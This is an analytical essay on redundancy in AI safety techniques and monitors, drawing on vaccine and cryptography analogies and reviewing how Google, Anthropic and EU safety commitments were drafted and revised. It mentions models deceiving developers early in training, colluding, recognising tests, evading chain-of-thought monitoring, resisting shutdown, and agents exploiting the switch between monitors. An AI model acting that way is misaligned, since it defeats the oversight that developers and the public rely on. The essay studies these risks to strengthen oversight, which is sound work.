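A second monitor's independence from the main one can matter more than its detection rate. If engineers halve the second monitor's failures to 5% but don't fix the cause of failure it shares with the main monitor, the two together still miss about 3.1% of incidents. If they instead use a second monitor that misses 20% of incidents but shares no cause of failure with the main one, the two together miss 2%. A developer that ranks the candidates by detection rate alone would choose the less useful one.

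### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to find out how many causes of failure AI safety techniques share. They start with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

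The paper then compares seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and asks whether each would be vulnerable to seven conditions:

- High cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, often because it makes their models less capable.
- Extreme or sudden progress: models become far more capable than people, or improve in large jumps.
- Early deception: models start pretending to share their developers' goals early in training.
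- Collusion: AI systems cooperate against the people using them to check one another.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
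| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the highly rated ones | All except high cost and collusion |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI supplies the ratings, guided by written principles | All except high cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may outperform it | All except high cost |
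| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except early deception; high cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, and alter it | Early deception, dangerous generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the combined result | High cost, dangerous generalisation |
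| Scientist AI | A system explains observations and answers questions, but pursues no goals | High cost; extreme progress and collusion are unclear |

The three techniques at the top of the table need few resources and fit the way developers already build models. But they share five of the seven failure conditions, so using all three gives much less protection than one would expect from three techniques. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses are resource-intensive or would need a different kind of model. Debate and representation engineering complement each other best because, according to the table, only dangerous generalisation could defeat both.

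Dung and Mai recommend keeping some methods in reserve for when conditions change. Their example is a model that resists being shut down. It isn't clear whether current training will produce this behaviour on a large scale, but if it does, developers would benefit from having another training method that makes it less likely. They also conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with the other techniques.

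The analysis is theoretical and is presented as exploratory and highly uncertain. A mark in the table means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a condition, but the table doesn't show how likely that condition is. Two techniques could share five unlikely failure conditions, or one that is almost certain to occur, so we can't read a value of $\beta$ off the table. Some of the judgements are also inconsistent. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, while the text says that systems trained this way may be prone to both.

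The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which Dung and Mai think are promising additions because they differ from the seven techniques. The paper gives some indirect support to monitors that examine a model's internal activity, since representation engineering uses similar evidence and has an unusual set of weaknesses. But the result may not carry over, because representation engineering has to change bad behaviour and a monitor only has to detect it.

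The paper also raises the problem of compatibility. Nobody has shown that debate works in training a leading model, and a Scientist AI would in the long run need to be trained from scratch. Techniques like these may be excellent subjects for research, but they can't replace the technique in use within weeks of an incident.

### Several vaccines at once

The American government faced a similar choice in the Covid-19 pandemic, but had much more money to spend. It announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, aiming to produce 300 million doses of vaccine and have the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, said in the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020) that he and his colleagues decided on the first day not to rely on a single vaccine or technology. They wanted two vaccines of each of four types, to guard against failure, delay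 and poor execution.

In the end they backed six candidates of three types. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains how the types differ. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give the body's cells genetic instructions for making the virus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. Viral-vector vaccines use a harmless virus to carry the instructions, and protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself. Only the protein type had already succeeded in licensed vaccines.

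An invented example shows why the programme wanted several types and more than one candidate of each. Suppose each type has a 60% chance of working against the virus, and each candidate of a working type has a 50% chance of success. A single candidate then has a 30% chance of success. Six candidates of one type have a 59% chance of producing at least one success, because all six fail if that type doesn't work. Two candidates of each of three types have an 83% chance.

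The vaccine types that nobody had licensed before turned out best. In December 2020 regulators authorised two mRNA vaccines, from Moderna and from Pfizer and BioNTech, each with an efficacy of about 95%. At the end of January 2021 neither protein vaccine had been authorised, and one had not begun its final trials. A programme that had backed only protein vaccines, the familiar type, would probably have waited longer, though having all the money and attention might have sped them up somewhat.

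The second mRNA candidate was useful as a source of supply, even though the first also succeeded and didn't need a backup. By the end of January, the makers of the two authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March.

This range of candidates was expensive. GAO put federal obligations at about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Perna (2021), the operation's chief operating officer, testified in *On Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* that contracts came to more than $31 billion, including those for treatments and supplies. The Congressional Research Service (2020) listed contracts with Janssen, Novavax and the Sanofi-GSK partnership totalling about $5.1 billion. None of these three had an authorised vaccine at the end of January 2021. But Covid-19 had killed about 449,000 Americans by early February, so the cost of unused candidates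 was small compared with the harm that a faster vaccine could prevent.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the government helped fund Moderna's development work, but Pfizer and BioNTech took part only through advance purchases. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* describes their contract as $2 billion for 100 million doses once Pfizer had a working vaccine. An AI developer or regulator could make outside groups a similar offer, paying for a monitor only if it reached a stated detection rate on incidents its makers had not seen.

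The candidates could still fail for the same reasons. All six trained the immune system to recognise the spike protein, so a large enough change in that protein could have weakened them all. Their makers also competed for scarce materials and trained workers. Staff at one factory told GAO that items that used to arrive within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks. Two AI monitors can have a similar hidden dependence if both need the same computing cluster or logging system.

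### Backup algorithms in cryptography

Cryptographers have kept backup algorithms for longer and with less urgency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that sets many encryption standards, has twice chosen a backup for an algorithm that still worked.

The earlier case concerns hash functions, which turn a file into a short code, or digest, that serves as its fingerprint. Any change to the file should change the digest, and nobody should be able to construct another file with the same digest. In 2005 researchers found that SHA-1, a widely used hash function, was weaker than its designers had intended. NIST already had a stronger standard, SHA-2, but feared that similar attacks might eventually break it too.

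The agency opened a public competition for a new algorithm on 2 November 2007, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition*. NIST's final report describes how it accepted 51 of the 64 entries, then cut the field to 14 and later to five. Outside experts had 18 months to examine the finalists. NIST chose an algorithm called Keccak as SHA-3 on 2 October 2012, almost five years after the competition opened.

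By then the fear had faded. SHA-2 had held up well, and NIST (2012) considered it secure and suitable for general use. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had helped design a competing finalist, wrote that a version of SHA-2 was "still looking good" (quoted in Computerwoche's *Encryption algorithm with sponge construction picked to succeed SHA-2*, 2012). Route Fifty's *Why agencies don't have to upgrade to a new crypto hash* (2012) added that SHA-3 was not much faster overall than SHA-2.

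SHA-3 was a good result for a programme that began in an alarm, and it was valuable mainly as insurance. SHA-1 was being phased out, so without SHA-3 there would have been no approved alternative if SHA-2 failed. NIST's Tim Polk expected that an attack on SHA-2 would most likely not work on SHA-3, because the designs are so different. NIST did not rush people off SHA-2, and Polk advised anyone still using SHA-1 for digital signatures to move to SHA-2 instead of waiting for SHA-3.

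The later case concerns quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. In 2024 NIST published a standard for ML-KEM, an algorithm intended to resist them, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public network. On 11 March 2025, NIST chose HQC as a backup (NIST, 2025). ML-KEM relies on the mathematics of structured lattices and HQC on error-correcting codes, so a mathematical discovery that breaks one may well leave the other intact. HQC needs more computing resources, and NIST still recommends ML-KEM for general use. NIST accepted a slower backup to get one based on different mathematics, which is the same trade as choosing the independent monitor that misses 20%.

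HQC hasn't yet had to replace anything. NIST expected to finish the standard in 2027, so ML-KEM would have no finished backup of this kind for about three years after its own standard was published. Using different mathematics also doesn't protect against careless use, because an attacker who steals a key can read the messages whichever algorithm produced it.

People have been slow to switch to better algorithms even when they were available. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a NIST guide to replacing algorithms, describes how long past changes took. NIST introduced the encryption method Triple DES in 1999 as a temporary solution. A stronger successor existed from 2001, but NIST did not disallow Triple DES until 2024. The agency now recommends that everyone stop using the hash function SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after researchers found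 a weakness in it. Many old systems could use only one algorithm, and their owners feared that switching would cut them off from others who had not switched.

The guide therefore recommends building modular systems, so that engineers can insert a new algorithm without redesigning the rest. It also advises standards bodies to specify the successor while the current algorithm is still sound. The developers of a secure email standard did this with AES, the successor to Triple DES. They introduced support for it in 2004 and made it compulsory in 2010.

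Barker and colleagues also discuss hybrid algorithms, which combine a traditional algorithm with a quantum-resistant one on the assumption that at least one will stay strong. Unlike HQC, which is held in reserve, a hybrid gives users a second layer of protection immediately. But it also makes the system more complicated, and may require a second change when the traditional algorithm has to be removed.

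Supporting several algorithms also creates a risk, because an attacker may be able to trick the system into choosing the weakest one. This is known as a downgrade attack. An AI developer with two monitors faces a similar risk if an agent can access the mechanism that switches between them. That mechanism needs controls at least as strong as those on the monitors.

### What a reserve needs in an AI laboratory

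An AI developer's backup technique will lose its usefulness faster than NIST's. HQC can stay unused for years because new computers don't change the mathematics it relies on. A monitor can become obsolete while unused, so the developer has to keep checking that it still works.

A reserve monitor also needs specific people to maintain it. *Maintaining Warp Speed* reports that the vaccine programme had identified leaders for specific products who could move a product to its next stage and release money quickly. The reserve monitor needs at least one such leader, and enough colleagues to keep it working when someone leaves. These people should not also answer the main monitor's alerts, because they would then abandon the reserve in the next alarm, when the developer is most likely to need it.

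Running the reserve technique can take little computing. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it watches. If the reserve uses the same amount per unit of activity, running it on a random 5% of that activity adds about 1% to the computing used for inference. Trials on recorded and staged incidents add more. The developer should set this capacity aside in advance, since other teams will usually have a more urgent use for it.

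The developer should run those trials on every new model and measure how often the two techniques fail together. Suppose the developer tests both monitors on 200 staged incidents and each misses 20. If the failures are independent, about two incidents should get past both. If seven do, the monitors miss 3.5% together, as in the earlier example, and the engineers can study those seven for a common cause. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, and the true overlap may be larger because staged incidents contain only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of.

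A fair comparison requires giving both techniques the same test. According to Perna, the vaccine programme arranged for its final trials to measure the same outcomes in the same way so that officials could compare the candidates. An AI developer would likewise need both teams to agree on what counts as a catch.

The last requirement is that staff practise the handover. Warp Speed's leaders held weekly sessions with the states and other partners to rehearse vaccine distribution, and deliveries of both mRNA vaccines began within 24 hours of authorisation. A laboratory could practise by letting the reserve monitor take over one group of research jobs for a day. The main monitor could keep running silently so that nothing is left unwatched, and staff would afterwards compare what each had caught. They would also learn how long the switch took, whether alerts reached the right people and whether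 those people understood them. If the switch takes three weeks, the developer will have to pause work for that long or leave it unprotected.

Organisations find it easier to pay for keeping a second technique ready while they are frightened. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticises the vaccine programme for being reactive, limited in time and specific to Covid-19. Once the early vaccines existed, the programme turned to buying and distributing them and neglected future needs. In 2025, *Balancing Innovation and Equity* warned that announced cuts in American funding would damage preparation for an influenza pandemic if they lasted. A reserve monitor can also lose its funding after a quiet year, even though such a year is weak evidence that the main monitor will work on the next model.

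### The case for concentrating effort

Google DeepMind has given the most detailed argument for focusing on techniques that fit today's models. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say it is plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that developers could put in place quickly if necessary. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

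This plan assumes that developers will keep building leading AI systems in broadly the current way, by applying more computing power and data and better algorithms to learning and search. Shah and colleagues support this assumption with six claims. These three inputs have driven progress so far, they can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years, and further growth should keep making models more capable. No mature alternative shows similar promise, and any alternative would start far behind in expertise and investment. Continued success with the current approach will also reduce the incentive to fund alternatives.

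The last group of claims is about increasing returns in AI development itself. If the industry is stuck with one way of building models, safety researchers have good reason to work on that one, even if another would have been safer, because even a perfect technique is no protection if it only works on models that nobody builds.

Google DeepMind's plan combines training that aims to make a model behave as intended with monitoring and access controls that should limit the damage if the training fails. Shah and colleagues also consider what would happen if their assumption about AI progress were wrong. If progress stalled, much of their work would matter less, but there would also be less danger. If a new way of building AI took over, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate and the company would have to fundamentally rethink its approach.

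A developer that is willing to reconsider its approach but has no second technique ready would still have to invent one. A technique can also fail long before anyone abandons the current approach, which Google DeepMind defines so broadly that it includes even the looped transformers that worried safety experts. A developer that accepts Google DeepMind's argument therefore still needs a second technique for current models. The argument only weakens the case for spending heavily on techniques that need a different kind of model.

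Limited money and staff are the other reason to concentrate on one technique. Suppose that ten people working on one technique can keep its chance of failing in the next year down to 10%, and that if five people work on each of two techniques, each has a 25% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is about 6%, so splitting the team would be safer. But if 30% of each technique's failures come from a cause that makes both fail, that chance is about 11%, slightly worse than the 10% for a single technique.

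An uneven split may do better. Suppose that eight people can keep the main technique's failure rate at 12%, while two people maintain a crude reserve that fails half the time. If 30% of the main technique's failures would also defeat the reserve, both fail about 8% of the time. But if losing two people raises the main technique's failure rate to 15%, both fail 9.5% of the time, and the reserve is hardly worth maintaining. A very small safety team may therefore be right to concentrate on one technique.

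Even wealthy funders have to choose which projects to support. In 2018 CEPI, an international organisation that finances vaccines for epidemics, was considering 16 projects with a combined budget of $390 million but had only $140 million, according to *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections*. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* argues that governments can spread their money over many types of vaccine, but that even large multinational companies can't invest in a wide variety of risky projects.

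A similar division of labour would suit AI safety. A developer can fund a main technique and one modest reserve for the models it runs. Governments are better placed to fund techniques such as Scientist AI, which would make a company's products less competitive for years. Dung and Mai suggest publicly financed programmes for this purpose, because these aren't under the same pressure to keep up with rivals. Such programmes would have to start well before an alarm, since the SHA-3 competition took almost five years even though NIST already had a working standard to fall back on.

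## Writing the commitment so that it can be revised

A developer may have a reserve monitor ready and still be unable to use it, because a published policy or a law names the old one. People often write these policies and laws during an alarm, when nobody knows how long the technique will work. The wording can determine whether replacing the technique later requires an internal memo, an embarrassing public retreat or a new law.

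### Four ways to write the same promise

Suppose a developer wants to promise that it will monitor the agents it runs internally. The promise can specify a method or a result, make the method depend on a condition, or set an expiry date. The clauses in the table are invented examples.

| Form | Sample clause | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | "An AI reviewer will read the chain of thought of every internal agent." | The developer keeps the promise even if the reasoning no longer reveals anything, and breaks it by moving to a better monitor that reads something else. |
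| Result | "Our monitoring will catch at least 90% of staged serious incidents in each quarterly test." | The staged incidents may be too easy, or the agents may recognise them as tests. |
| Condition | "We will rely on reading the chain of thought only while our models' time horizon without written reasoning is below one hour." | The limit may be wrong, or a new model may pass it before a replacement exists. |
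| Expiry | "Permission to run internal agents under the present monitor ends on 30 June 2027 unless the safety board renews it after new tests." | The monitor may stop working sooner, or the board may renew it out of habit. |

Naming a method in the commitment has advantages in an alarm. Staff know right away what to do, and an outsider can check whether they did it. The developer can also write the clause before anyone has measured how well the method works, so for the first few weeks it may be the only promise the developer can honestly make.

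Committing to a result leaves the engineers free to change the method, but the strength of the commitment then depends on the test, including how many staged incidents it uses. If the pass mark is 90%, a monitor that really catches 85% of incidents would pass a test of 20 incidents about 40% of the time, and a test of 200 about 3% of the time. A clause that gives the percentage but not the size of the test is therefore much weaker than it appears.

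A condition records why the developer trusts the technique and when to stop trusting it. It also needs to specify what the developer will do then. Otherwise, a developer that finds its monitor inadequate will have no instructions.

The sample clause puts the expiry date on the permission to run the agents, so the people who want to run them have to produce the evidence for renewal. If the monitoring expired instead, the agents would keep running without it, and anyone who found monitoring a nuisance would only have to wait for it to end.

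### Google's clause on monitoring

The 4 February 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* named a safety method and a condition under which it might no longer be enough. It set two levels for a model's "instrumental reasoning", roughly its ability to work out how to achieve its goals. A Level 1 model understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google's safeguard for such models was an automated monitor that read the chain of thought in high-stakes uses. With a Level 2 model, Google could not rule out the danger even with the monitor running.

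Under the framework, Google would treat a model as having reached Level 2 once a developer could no longer successfully argue either that the model was below Level 1 or that the monitor was good enough to catch it. The argument about the monitor needed support from a "control evaluation", in which testers attack the safeguards to see whether they would hold against a model trying to get round them.

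This was good drafting. Google defined Level 2 by the failure of its own technique, so nobody had to guess years ahead which ability would cause the failure. But in the table of safeguards, the entry for Level 2 was "Future work". Elsewhere, the framework said only that a response plan "may" put a model on hold if the available safeguards were not enough.

Google loosened the clause in two steps. In September 2025 it kept both levels but called them illustrative, and said only that it might apply monitoring. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, dropped Level 2 and kept the description of Level 1 almost word for word under a new name. Google now promises that when a model reaches that level, it will periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment, and add safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable. The framework still mentions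 chain-of-thought monitoring, as an example of such a safeguard.

The new text protects better against lock-in because Google can replace its monitor without changing the policy. The assessments are also a firmer promise than anything in the illustrative version. But Google has dropped the statement that monitoring will eventually stop being enough, which was the most useful part of the old clause. It has also moved the ability that used to define Level 1 from its "critical" category to a "tracked" one, meant for risks of significant but not severe harm. Models in the tracked category need a risk assessment but no safety case. The version history in Google's 2026 framework records that misalignment now shares a category with automated AI research, but it doesn't include the removal of Level 2 or a reason for it.

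Less than five months later, AISI's tests of OpenAI's Astra suggested that a leading model had gained abilities that could help it evade this kind of monitoring. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. If models' ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so the yearly review is mostly a fallback. The early review matters more, but it depends on someone noticing the problem.

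### How Anthropic loosened its required tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its safety framework eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. It published its reasons as it went, so the framework is a good record of how such a document changes in use.

The original version prescribed methods in detail. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. It also required Anthropic to repeat its evaluations every three months, use the equivalent of 1% of a model's computing to get the best performance out of it, and leave a sixfold margin of scale between the model and the danger level.

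In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four shortcomings. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with ones it thought better, although the policy arguably required it to amend the policy text first. Some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it write out its reasoning. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody knew how to predict that margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

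Two of these are good examples of lock-in to a method. Better autonomy tests were available, but the policy's wording was an obstacle to using them, and the sixfold margin was a precise number with no scientific basis. The three-month schedule also did some harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose changelog covers every version, explains that the schedule pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. But leaving out basic techniques was poor testing, which a more flexible policy would not prevent.

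Version 2.0, released with the review, replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the danger level. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Version 2.0 also extended the schedule to six months and rewrote the controls for ASL-3, the next level up, as results to achieve. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Anthropic thought this promise was needlessly complicated.

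A small amendment in May 2025 is harder to assess. Version 2.2 stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to it. The argument is sensible, but eight days later Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, with Claude Opus 4. A company that narrows a requirement just before it has to meet it will look as if it is changing the rule to make compliance easier.

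By early 2026 the more flexible tests were becoming less useful too. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that the possibility was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. This was a reasonable response, because it added another source of evidence before the old one failed completely.

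### Dropping the pledge to pause

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The main thing it dropped was a pledge in the original policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

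The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone, because the danger to society depends on all developers together. It argues that if one developer pauses and the rest carry on, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research on leading models. A unilateral pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

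Some conditional promises remain, and they apply to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.

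Neither covers what is probably the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the new policy among his complaints about the company, objecting that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Thezvi agrees that the costs were substantial.

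Anthropic could have kept its pledge to stop unless the safeguards are adequate and still rewritten every test. The pledge doesn't specify a technique, so it can't become obsolete when models change. Anthropic's experience with rigid tests is therefore no argument for dropping it, and the case for doing so has to rest on competition alone. That case is respectable but unproven. A leading company that pauses might lose influence, as Anthropic fears, but its pause might also persuade regulators or rivals to act. A company that has said in advance that it won't pause alone gives up that possibility.

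Later events are some evidence that Anthropic will slow down without being bound to. Version 3.1 made clear in April that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that these included postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a real sacrifice when, as he noted, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic chose both the date and the length, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do if safety required a year-long pause.

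Anthropic has kept changing the policy, rewording the threshold for automated research in version 3.1 and again in version 3.4, in July 2026. Under the latest wording, the test is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and the overall pace stayed constant. This is defensible, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the same definition determines when the promises about delay apply and when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, so a technical clarification can postpone several duties at once.

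### A number in European law

Legislators face the same drafting problem and are slower to fix mistakes. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed capable enough to qualify if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it.

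This condition clause uses the number for good reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts. It doesn't depend on how a model behaves in a test, so a model that recognises tests can't affect it. The Act also uses it only to decide which developers, namely those above the threshold, must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

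Training compute is a stand-in for ability, though, and the relation between the two keeps changing because better algorithms get more from the same compute. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a rate that Anthropic's policy uses as an illustration. After two years, a developer could build the equivalent of a model that takes $10^{25}$ operations today with $10^{25}/9$ operations, or about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$, well below the threshold.

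Developers can also add ability after training. A model that reasons for longer before answering uses more computing each time someone runs it, and none of that counts towards the total. OpenAI found that a smaller model could nearly match a larger one by reasoning for longer. Better software around an agent also adds ability without adding to the total. Reinforcement learning is less of a problem, because the Act's recitals count computing that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data.

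The threshold can also include too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross $10^{25}$ with models that are far from the frontier. Lowering the threshold to include efficient models would bring in even more of these.

The Act has three ways to correct such errors. A developer above the line can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below the line, using criteria such as its test results, abilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the number itself, or add other benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

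That is quick for legislation, but one or two generations of models may appear in the meantime. Designating individual models is probably the more useful correction in an alarm, because the Commission doesn't have to settle on a new number first.

The Commission's power to amend the number expires five years after 1 August 2024, but renews automatically unless Parliament or the governments object. Automatic renewal is a sensible default for a power to correct mistakes, since losing that power would freeze the number. But if permission to rely on a particular monitor renewed automatically, its expiry date would no longer force anyone to review it.

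### Duties that leave the method open

Other rules don't prescribe any numbers or methods. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. They must describe how they set their thresholds, but the state doesn't choose the thresholds. If they materially change the framework, they must publish their reasons within 30 days.

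This avoids locking the whole industry into one technique, but it also discourages developers from being specific. A developer now has a legal duty to follow its own text, so the more precisely it describes a safeguard, the more ways it has to break the law. Anthropic handles California's requirements in a separate document, and Calvin also complains that this document is weaker than the main policy and doesn't bind the company to anything on internal use. If he is right, the law has led one of the more forthcoming developers to put less in writing.

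The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which METR also quotes, is more demanding. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. This triggers a review whenever a new model reaches the top tier, because the developer then has to define another. Anthropic dropped a similar commitment in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

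On 29 September 2026, six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On that description, the accord specifies who should review a company's safety work but not what they should measure. This makes it easy to change techniques, but it also means that an auditor could confirm that a monitor is running without finding out whether it catches anything.

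Anthropic's own policy shows how wide that gap can be. It requires an outside review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A separate review of the company's risk reports does cover their reasoning and evidence. An audit clause that leaves the method open should at least require the auditor to report a result, such as the share of staged incidents that the monitor caught.

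### Why flexible promises are hard to trust

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies. All twelve policies provided for revision, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Outsiders have good reason to question a promise that a company can rewrite when keeping it becomes expensive, and the commercial pressure to do so is growing. Anthropic, for example, has filed to sell shares to the public.

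If a company can remove useless requirements without asking anyone, it can also remove useful ones. Defenders of this flexibility can cite Anthropic's sixfold margin, which nobody could measure, and better tests that a strict reading of the text would have delayed. Critics can cite the amendment made eight days before ASL-3 took effect.

Suppose a developer proposes ten revisions to its commitment over two years. Seven improve protection by 1 unit each, and three weaken it by 3 units each, perhaps because a product is late.

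| Who decides | Effect on protection |
| --- | --- |
| No revisions allowed | 0 |
| The developer alone, which adopts all ten | 7 − 9 = −2 |
| A reviewer who approves 80% of the improvements and 20% of the weakenings | 5.6 − 1.8 = 3.8 |
| The same reviewer, so slow that each change is in force for only half as long | 1.9 |

With these numbers, a rigid promise is better than one the developer can change freely, and a decent reviewer, even a slow one, is better than either. If only one of the ten revisions were a weakening, free revision would give 9 − 3 = 6 and the reviewer would give 7.2 − 0.6 = 6.6, so the reviewer would add little. A slow reviewer (3.3) would be worse than free revision. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often companies weaken their policies for bad reasons, which is hard to settle because they rarely announce it.

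### Making it harder to weaken a promise

One remedy is to allow any change that gives equal or better protection. Anthropic does this for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The details may change, but the measures must stay "equally or more robust", and the company will publish updates in its risk reports.

A clause that lets a developer replace a safety technique with one of equal protection works well if someone can measure protection, but it also has to say what "equal" refers to. Suppose a monitor caught 90% of staged incidents when the developer adopted it and catches 60% now, and a replacement catches 75%. If the replacement has to match the original 90%, the developer is stuck with the 60% monitor. If it only has to match the current 60%, protection can decline a little with every model without anyone breaking a rule. The developer should be free to switch to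 the 75% monitor at once, but should also have to make up the missing 15 points by other means, such as restricting what the agents can do.

The comparison should also cover all the safeguards together, so that a new monitor gets credit for being independent of the rest.

Another provision in Anthropic's policy is directly relevant to lock-in. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and it could adopt something similar at no greater cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it. The duty is weak because Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything, and it doesn't cover techniques that no competitor has adopted. Still, few developers have written down any obligation to look at what others are doing.

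Publishing reasons takes little effort and helps more than one might expect. People can argue with Anthropic about insiders only because it explained its reasoning, whereas Google's silence about Level 2 leaves people guessing. Reasons are most useful when they refer to something others can check, as in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways round its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them, with a target date of 1 January 2027. In October it reported that it had met the goal, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, but it had fixed the standard beforehand, so it couldn't quietly choose an easier one. Publishing reasons doesn't prevent bad changes, however,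 since a company can explain a bad change clearly and still make it.

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewer. It must also approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous. But it cannot veto changes to the policy that contains these rules. Giving it that power would be a small change to the wording and would answer much of the criticism.

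Amodei has proposed going further, with regulators who could block the training or release of a model if the risks were unacceptable. This would also deal with Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, since the same rule would bind its competitors. But regulators can get attached to a technique too, and they have less reason to hurry. A developer should therefore be able to add a safeguard or tighten a limit the same day, and only changes that might reduce protection should have to wait for approval.

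Put together, a clause for the monitor might read:

> Our monitoring will catch at least 90% of the serious incidents in a 200-incident test. People outside the monitoring team will write a new test for each new frontier model. The monitoring currently reads the chain of thought. Permission to run internal agents under this method lasts six months, and ends early if a new model causes the monitoring to miss the target. We may switch at any time to a method that catches more incidents in the same test, but if we have missed the target, we must restrict the agents until we reach it again. For any change that could reduce protection, we must publish our reasons and get the outside trustees' approval.

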